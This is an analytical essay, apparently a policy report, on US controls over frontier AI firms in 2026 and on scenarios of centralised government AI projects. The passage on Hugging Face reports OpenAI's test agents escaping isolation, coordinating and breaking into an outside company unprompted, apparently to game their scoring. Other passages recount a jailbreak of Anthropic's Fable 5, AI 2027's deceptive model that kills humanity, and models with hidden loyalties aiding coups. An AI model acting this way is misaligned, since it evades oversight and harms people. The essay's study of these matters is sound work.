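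On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, given how many companies sell software to the department. Morse thinks a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a fairly thin basis for a forecast (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not ruled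 on the request by 20 November.

### OpenAI takes the work, and the NSA keeps Anthropic

Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the department's classified networks. OpenAI says it also opposes mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ryan concludes that the department accepted from OpenAI the same principle it had refused to accept from Anthropic.

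This may be too generous to OpenAI. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in thinking so. Outsiders cannot check whether he was right, because the work is classified. If OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's were, the department is very unlikely to have objected to the limits themselves. If they are looser, the department got what it wanted from a competitor almost immediately.

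According to Insurance Journal, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the government access to their models for a voluntary testing programme at the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic are also in the programme. The agreements cover evaluation before release and do not settle how the military may use a model afterwards.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company in Washington, as did technology trade associations, former heads of the armed services' civilian departments and 149 former judges. The trade associations had a commercial reason to worry, because their members had built Anthropic's models into products they sold to the government and now had to work out which of those products they could still offer.

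Other parts of the government soon wanted to work with Anthropic again. In April the company announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials and discussed working together on it, and the press reported around then that the NSA and NASA had begun to use it. Insurance Journal reported in June that the NSA was still working with the company. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the department was relying on a supplier that its secretary had called a threat to national security. Lin treated this as evidence that the government had never really feared sabotage.

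### Who should set limits on military AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The accusation reflects a serious argument about democracy: voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If another company refused to let its model help defend an ally because the company's owner disliked that country, many people who welcome Anthropic's two limits would be appalled. Yet a general right for suppliers to set limits would protect both refusals.

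Thayer (2026), a fellow at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, makes the practical case for the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier taking on essential military work and then keeping control over lawful uses of its product, because the armed forces would have to plan around the supplier's judgement as well as their own.

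Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed only the right to decide what his own company would sell, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026) notes that cloud and software companies routinely negotiate acceptable uses with their customers.

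The department's formula also assumes that elected representatives have decided what is lawful, but they had little say in the secret court ruling that allowed the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk. A telephone company that had agreed to "all lawful uses" of its records would have had no contractual reason to object. Legislation is a much better safeguard than a supplier's refusal, but when a programme is secret, the supplier may be the only one able to object.

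The two sides' arguments are more compatible than their rhetoric suggests. The government can have the right to buy only from companies that accept its terms without having the right to ruin one that declines. Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic went far beyond choosing a supplier. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is harder to judge, since it mainly controls how the department spends its own money but also publicly labels an American company a security risk over conditions the company had stated openly. If the ruling stands, other developers will know before they negotiate that refusing a use could get them the same label. Congress could avoid much of this by banning the two uses, since "all lawful uses" would then exclude them for every supplier.

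### How much a replaceable company can refuse

Anthropic kept its model from being used for two purposes, but it could not stop the Defense Department from pursuing them with another company's model. The department had a replacement for Anthropic within hours. In Seoul in 2024, by contrast, soldiers who worked slowly helped to defeat President Yoon's martial law because he had no one at hand to replace them that night.

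Anthropic had the most bargaining power where its models were better than the alternatives. Michael was still negotiating the day after Hegseth signed the determination, and the White House wanted to talk again once Mythos appeared. Such a lead may not last long. By June, British government tests already rated a version of ChatGPT among the strongest models at cyber tasks. A company without rivals could refuse more effectively, but the government would also have more reason to force it to comply. The threat to use the Defense Production Act only made sense if Claude was hard to replace.

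Developers could in theory refuse together. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, ask Congress for help or compel the companies to drop them. But each company would have gained by abandoning a joint refusal, as OpenAI's new business shows. Jointly withholding technology from an elected government would also be much harder to defend than declining a contract alone, and might break antitrust law.

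Qwest gained nothing over its rivals by turning down the NSA, and Anthropic lost business because of its refusal. Anthropic's exclusion has no end date, though Hegseth or a successor could withdraw it at any time. Accepting the department's terms might not persuade them to do so, because the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract said.

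## US controls on frontier AI models, June to December 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that led the company to withdraw its two newest models from all customers worldwide. The department lifted the restriction after 18 days. By early October the White House had asked OpenAI to delay a release, completed but not published a framework for vetting new models, and put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of coordinating AI policy. None of these steps required a new law or a declared emergency.

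### Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Mythos model, which had prompted the White House to resume talks with the company in April, could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic delayed a general release and gave a preview to about 150 organisations so that they could repair their systems first, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Officials wanted to examine any similar model before its public release, and an early draft of Trump's executive order on AI gave them 90 days to examine each one. Trump refused to sign that draft in May, hours before the planned ceremony, because he thought it might make American companies lose their lead over China.

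The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the version of the order signed on 2 June, sets up a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate". A developer may then choose to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", and may select those partners together with officials. The order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners can have a model before everyone else gets it.

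Christopher Koopman, who runs a pro-technology think tank, pointed out that only part of this is voluntary: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." Under the order alone, the label has little effect on a company, but it would matter much more if another agency used it as a reason to act.

The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI. This clause limits only what officials may set up under that section, though the White House has since cited it as proof that no licensing exists. Another clause preserves every power that departments already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

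The order has no expiry date and does not require a report to Congress. Any president could cancel it with a signature, as Trump cancelled Biden's AI order in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, which would leave gaps in the government's knowledge. It also describes a memorandum of 5 June in which the president told the security agencies to work with industry to give their staff wide access to the most advanced models. The same agencies therefore help judge how dangerous a model is and want to use it.

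### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked dangerous cyber requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme named Project Glasswing.

The US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, and gave no specific details of the danger. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for all of them.

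Researchers at Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had found a way round Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of the problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

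Later tests gave Anthropic's account some support. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method had made Fable write code to exploit one flaw, and that every other model the company tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If this is accurate, the department had withdrawn a product from hundreds of millions of people over a fairly small risk. Officials may not have known this on 12 June, and a warning from one of Anthropic's main investors must have been hard to dismiss.

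### Whether using a model counts as an export

The department used an "is informed" letter. Export restrictions normally appear in published rules, but this kind of letter lets the department's export bureau tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The public gets no notice or chance to comment beforehand. The bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world.

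Few people in government had to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). The public learned the letter's contents only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

It is doubtful that the law allowed so wide a ban. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that letting someone use a model is different. A user in Toronto gets answers from the model but never sees its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The letter also cited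 a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, which would be a weak basis for cutting off users in Canada. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that members thought existing law did not cover it.

The department had two possible replies. First, a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation, so access may eventually give away part of the technology. Second, some answers could be controlled technology if they contained what someone needs to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein, who suggested the second argument, thinks the government's legal case was at least plausible. Both arguments could justify watching for suspicious users or blocking certain answers, but they are much weaker grounds for barring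 a Canadian from routine uses such as asking about a spreadsheet.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the judges little to decide. The attempt to stop The Progressive's article on the hydrogen bomb ended in much the same way, leaving the government's legal claim untested and available to use again.

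### What Anthropic agreed to

The department first relaxed the ban on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). About 100 American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

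*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) summarises a letter in which Lutnick gave three reasons for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

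Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.
- It will assign staff and a significant amount of computing to joint security research.
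- It will help to write a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

It also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years. It also wants Congress to turn such rules into strong regulation that applies equally to every developer. Before June, Anthropic could have ended the testing and faced mainly criticism. The important change is that the department has now reserved the right to take Anthropic's best models off the market again if the company stops. Neither list gives an end date for the commitments.

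### GPT-5.6 and "customer by customer" approval

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a preview on 26 June with about 20 partners, a figure Quartz (2026) takes from Bloomberg. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo reported by The Information that the government was "approving access customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that, in practice, OpenAI submitted names and officials gave their views on them.

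OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had approved the release. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

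The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had every reason to agree because it had just watched the government remove a rival's best product from the market. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that developers now knew it could use them on anyone who ignored the June order's procedure. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. That describes the incentives fairly well, though a developer that refused a request would still have a better case in court than one that broke a licensing law.

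Hostility to Anthropic may explain why the June directive was so harsh, but it cannot explain the GPT-5.6 request. Pete Hegseth, who had expelled the company from the Pentagon, celebrated the directive in public, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on comparable models. Both facts support the suspicion that the directive was simply another punishment for Anthropic. Yet within two weeks OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, also faced a restriction, though it was milder and officials asked for it in advance.

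### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's 1 August deadline and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the administration had no plans to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order classifies the test and its threshold, but not the framework. A White House official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified.

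The companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The public does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Keeping the test secret is defensible, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is harder to justify the government's secrecy about how long a review may last or how a company can object to a decision. Firms that officials had not briefed also had to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they had not read, a problem Semafor had anticipated on the day of the meeting.

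### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest event yet to an AI emergency happened between the release of GPT-5.6 and the completion of the framework. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

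METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behavior. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI took a week to connect them with the attack.

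The government is not known to have sent OpenAI anything like the June letter to Anthropic. Its strongest measure of the year therefore came before the attack, over a jailbreak that had caused no known harm. This counts against a simple theory that worse crises bring larger seizures of power. The government may have responded differently partly because the two problems called for different remedies. Export controls can stop customers from using a model, but OpenAI's agents had escaped from an internal test, before there were any customers to cut off.

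### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September the developers themselves were asking for limits. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators.

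On 29 September Trump took a gentler course and signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that ignored it would mainly risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. That displeasure was a real deterrent after June, but it depends on what the president happens to care about.

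On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who has been pressing Congress to renew Section 702. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies.

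The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend the government's role in overseeing it. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will also review how agencies learn of hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and suggest better responses, including ones that use existing government powers. These last recommendations may matter most, since officials could adopt them without asking Congress.

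Clayton does not appear to be preparing to restrict the industry. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high." Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes that Clayton has no background in technology and that Trump has resisted tighter regulation because he fears it would help Chinese firms.

The Justice Department then created its own task force through a memorandum dated 13 October, which it announced on 5 November. The task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend which to pursue first, and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). At its request, federal prosecutors are to notify it when they seek to open an investigation and before they file charges. Its leaders answer to the Attorney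 General, Todd Blanche, who called the task force a way to "facilitate our partnership" with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force creates no new offences, and coordination could well prevent confusion, but it also means that political appointees could learn early about a case against a company the president likes or dislikes.

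### The new Congress

Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats in the 3 November elections, with 25 House races still undecided at the time of Novak's count in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Even if they won all 25, they would have 277 members, 13 short of the 290 needed to override a veto in a full House. From January they can still call witnesses, demand documents and withhold money. For example, the export bureau has asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Congress could make part of that money depend on publishing the framework, or on a report each time the bureau sends a letter like the one to Anthropic.

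Members of both parties had already raised doubts at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. But a Democratic majority will not necessarily want weaker controls. Senator Sanders, who called AI a national emergency on 2 December, wants far stronger controls than Trump does. The new Congress might well object to secrecy and favouritism while giving the government more power over AI.

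### Leicht's forecast

Anton Leicht argues in *Locked Down*, an essay from early August, that steps like these add up to lasting control by the security agencies without anyone planning it. In his account, each step begins with a real danger, officials go too far, critics force them to retreat part of the way, and "something usually sticks". This closely resembles Higgs's ratchet, with a series of small scares in place of a war.

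In his account, developers start to consult the government before each release because they fear what it might do otherwise. The NSA then sees the most capable models before anyone else, and officials who have four weeks with a model will notice that they could intervene. They can hold up a launch without forbidding it, through a slow test or a late phone call. As more information becomes classified, the agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide, and outsiders cannot check that claim. The government comes to rely on the companies for its strategic lead and for a rising stock market, and the companies accept more control to stay in business.

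By early December, much of what the government had done since June was still in place, in one form or another.

| Measure | How it can end | What remained in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | A president revokes it | The NSA's classified test and power to designate models |
| Fable and Mythos directive | Commerce lifted it after 18 days | Anthropic's commitments, and the option to reimpose the ban |
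| GPT-5.6 request | It ended with the general release | A precedent, but no formal duty |
| August framework | The administration changes it, or companies leave | Unpublished terms for government review |
| September accord | Companies stop complying | Promises with no legal force |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president dissolves it | A report due about 1 February, and a partner task force at the Justice Department |

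Two months after Leicht's essay appeared, Trump gave an intelligence chief the lead on AI policy. This is what one would expect if Leicht's account were right, and Kessler's remark about "tools at our disposal" also fits it closely.

Other evidence weighs against entrenchment. Opponents inside the administration cut the government's review from 90 days to 30. The directive lasted 18 days, and the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13. CAISI, a civilian body, tested GPT-5.6, so the intelligence agencies had not taken over the technical work. The September accord is weaker than some of its signatories had asked for, and the president believes most restrictions benefit China.

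If Leicht counts partial retreat as part of his pattern, almost any outcome confirms it. Keeping the ban on Fable would have counted as a lockdown, and now that the government has lifted it, the remaining commitments count as lasting control. The forecast is testable only if it means that each episode leaves the government with more control than the one before. In that case, the next year or two should bring longer reviews, more models held back, fewer civilian testers, or a developer that suffers for releasing a model against the government's wishes. If reviews get shorter and the government publishes its rules, Leicht is wrong, regardless of how many task forces exist. Six months and two restricted releases are too little evidence to judge the forecast.

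Trump's dislike of regulation is good evidence about US policy for the next two years, but not for the period after that. Almost none of the controls in the table depend on a statute, so his successor could abolish them quickly. A successor who liked them would inherit a working test, a legal instrument that no court has struck down, and companies used to asking the government first. In the terms used for other emergency measures, this is a fairly mild case of persistence so far.

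Leicht also thinks a government could use the most advanced AI to keep control of AI, by watching rival developers and tracking the chips they need. That would amount to lock-in. He expects this of truly powerful systems, and nothing in the events of 2026 tests it. The Fable episode suggests that such control is far off. When the government switched off the best American model, a Chinese one could still produce the exploit code that had caused the alarm.

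He thinks the dangers are real and the case for security controls is too strong to defeat. So instead of asking the government to stay out, he wants Congress, civilian agencies and independent evaluators to hold part of the power.

### Who gains from trusted-partner access

There are good reasons to give a dangerous model to a few organisations first. If it can find flaws in a bank's systems, the bank should have time to repair them before criminals get the same tool. It also makes sense to start with the companies whose software the most people use. Those companies are usually large, but the June order also calls for officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools.

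The same head start can be worth a lot of money. Suppose developers release a major model every three months and trusted partners get each one a month early (both figures are invented). A security company on the list would then have a better model than its unlisted competitors for four months of every year. It could use that time to sign customers who would not leave later. RCA similarly used its control of vacuum tubes against rival radio companies. But RCA owned the patents, whereas officials now help decide who gets early access.

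Smaller AI developers have fewer staff to spare for government reviews. OpenAI stationed technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions about GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised staff, computing resources and a team that watches for jailbreaks around the clock. Assigning five engineers to such work would take up a tenth of the staff at a laboratory of fifty people, but only 0.1% at a company of five thousand. A small developer that does not know the threshold for review also cannot tell investors whether its next model will need one.

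One large company can hold many roles at once, as Amazon does. It invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to the ban on Fable, its cloud service was one of the ways to access the GPT-5.6 preview, and it is helping Anthropic draft a standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. There is no evidence that Amazon abused these roles, and the ban presumably cost it sales. But a smaller company would struggle to compete with one involved in so many of the decisions.

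Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. The suspicion is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far. Comparing approved and refused applicants of similar size and security would test it better than checking whether the approved list is full of large companies, because officials choosing purely on security grounds might produce the same list. If the approved applicants gained customers during the preview and kept them after the general release, early access gave them a lasting advantage. If officials approved applicants with political connections more often than equally secure ones without, they showed favouritism. For developers, the main measure is the time between submitting a model and releasing it, and whether small laboratories wait longer than OpenAI does for models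 of similar ability.

Only the government and the developers hold most of these records. OpenAI knows which names it submitted for GPT-5.6 and which ones officials rejected. A congressional committee could ask for that list in January.

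## A single government-backed AI project: the scenarios

None of the American measures of 2026 merged AI companies or put a laboratory under government command. Several writers expect that step within a few years, usually because a frightening incident or a Chinese advance convinces officials that private companies can't be left in charge. Their scenarios are the most detailed accounts of how an American emergency could lock in authority. They are forecasts, one written as a story, and no such project exists.

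### Why a government might merge AI companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government AI project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In the essay *IV. The Project*, he expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the change in mood he expects to March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid-19 to shutting down within weeks. He thinks the trigger for AI might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons, a model that hacks critical systems by itself, or proof that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading laboratories.

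Aschenbrenner imagines that the government could form a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies, perhaps through defence contracts, without having to nationalise any of them. The laboratories would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thinks no start-up could protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that competing companies would rush through the most dangerous period. He also objects to a private chief executive commanding what could be the most powerful weapon in the world.

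Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also calls the project the only sane option. In a biography published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he says he founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he gains if investors believe AGI is close.

The idea has some official support. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which quotes the recommendation, suggests that the president might be able to centralise development through the Defense Production Act. The Act probably doesn't go that far, because it no longer includes a power to requisition property. The government would probably need a company's consent or a new law to take over its data centres.

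### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a similar story month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, leads the American AI race. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the company's newest model may be working against its developers. The White House, which also fears that OpenBrain has become too powerful, expands the company's government contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

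OpenBrain loses much of its lead over China by slowing down, so in November the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five American rivals and sell most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. The rivals' leaders accept this in return for places in the project. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Only the full committee can change the document setting out how the AI systems should behave. Every member can read the others' exchanges with the AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

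Admiral Bullard's seat at RCA gave the Navy a voice but little control. This committee is much stronger, because it decides whom the AI obeys. By April 2028 the AI is superintelligent. The committee gives both parties equal access to it during that year's presidential election, partly out of principle and partly because a member might expose any cheating. Voters hear only that a group of experts is in charge. AI 2027 describes this arrangement as unlikely to last. It treats two outcomes as plausible: the committee eventually hands control to elected institutions, or it uses the AI to subvert them. If it subverted them, it could probably stay in power indefinitely.

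In the other ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and the government deploys the company's AI throughout the armed forces and the administration. The AI has been deceiving everyone and eventually kills all humans.

### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could seize power with such systems. The report, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three dangers: AI workforces loyal to institutional leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities. All three would require AI far more capable than anything available when the report appeared.

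Even a dictator depends on soldiers, police, clerks and engineers. He has to pay, persuade or frighten them, and they can still refuse or work slowly, as some soldiers did in Seoul in 2024. A leader who could replace them with AI systems that followed only his orders would escape that constraint. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The leader could later discard the supporters who had helped him, so they couldn't constrain him either.

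A government might give its head of state control over military AI through decisions that seemed reasonable at the time. Heads of state often command the armed forces by law, so a demand that military AI obey them would sound proper. During a war or another emergency, officials might deploy the AI before anyone had decided how it should respond to illegal orders.

Copies of a single model also tend to behave more alike than people do. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of ten officers, each with an 80 per cent chance of obeying (the figures are invented). If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent (0.8¹⁰). If the officers are instead ten copies of one model, and there is an 80 per cent chance that its training has left it willing to obey, the order has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, because the copies all obey or all refuse. Real officers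 watch one another before deciding, which would narrow the gap. The same uniformity would protect a democracy if the developers had trained the model well, because every copy would refuse.

A hidden loyalty would be harder to notice. A model might appear to serve the public while favouring one person, and if it helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar thought in 2025 that adding a hidden loyalty to a prominent model would take a lot of technical work and that someone would probably notice. They expect this protection to weaken as AI systems take over the work of human researchers, because fewer people would then be able to see what a chief executive has asked for.

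Exclusive access could matter even if no army used AI. A few executives or officials might be the only people with a system that surpassed human experts at strategy, persuasion or hacking. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and that lead could become a very large gap in capability if AI sped up its own development. The government's 30-day early look at models under the June 2026 order is a mild version of this advantage.

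These dangers are plausible, but the historical evidence for them is indirect. The report counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to do the same. This suggests that the human check works, but it doesn't show how well laws, courts and elections would hold without it.

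### Presidential power without a coup

A president might gain much of this control lawfully. Rozenshtein's lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) takes its title from the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president should control everything the executive branch does. In practice no president could. Harry Truman joked that Eisenhower would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. The federal government has nearly three million employees, and Rozenshtein thinks even a diligent president can follow only 20 or 30 major issues.

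AI could change that. Officials could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo and draft rule against his likely wishes, even on subjects he had never considered. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency did something simpler when it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that pressed them to accept new terms or resign. Anyone can download Llama and run it, so Meta could not have refused the way Anthropic later did.

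Rozenshtein also describes four ways in which AI could widen what a president may do:

- **Emergency powers.** A foreign government uses AI to attack the power grid or the banks, and the president orders monitoring of network traffic and payments. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring stays.
- **Enforcement.** AI detects every breach of laws that Congress wrote on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases.
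- **Public debate.** The government floods social media with messages tailored to each voter. The Constitution doesn't limit how much the government itself may say.
- **Secrecy.** Military AI acts within seconds, and neither Congress nor the courts can review it properly, because the records are classified and nobody can fully explain the model's decisions.

Some of Rozenshtein's claims are less convincing than others. He says that emergencies used to be temporary and that AI would make them permanent, but he also counts more than 40 national emergencies that were already ongoing. He cites Trump's emergency tariffs as an example of the power that courts usually leave to presidents, though the Supreme Court struck them down four months after Rozenshtein spoke. He also imagines a government that punishes everyone equally. But a president who could detect every offence would still choose whom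 to prosecute, and selective prosecution would be far more useful against opponents.

His argument about control of the bureaucracy is the strongest, because it doesn't require an emergency or a deferential judge. Predicting what a president would want in a rule on wetlands is much harder than sorting emails, but the prediction need not be very good to influence officials. If they know that a model will compare their advice with the president's views, they may start to write advice they expect to match.

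| | Aschenbrenner's project | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Rozenshtein's emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A frightening AI capability, or proof of Chinese spying | A leaked warning about a model, then fear of losing to China | An AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure |
| Powers | Direction of a merged project through contracts and funding | Control of the leading AI and half of the world's AI computing capacity | Surveillance and screening of payments |
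| Who gains | Security agencies and the merged companies | A committee of executives and officials | The president |
| Planned end | No date; companies turn to civilian work once the danger passes | None | None |
| What remains | Military uses reserved for the government | Control that the committee may or may not give up | The monitoring systems |

Aschenbrenner at least expects the emergency phase to end. But the officials running the project would presumably judge when the danger had passed, just as Bush judged that it had not each time he renewed Stellar Wind.

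### How a temporary lead could last

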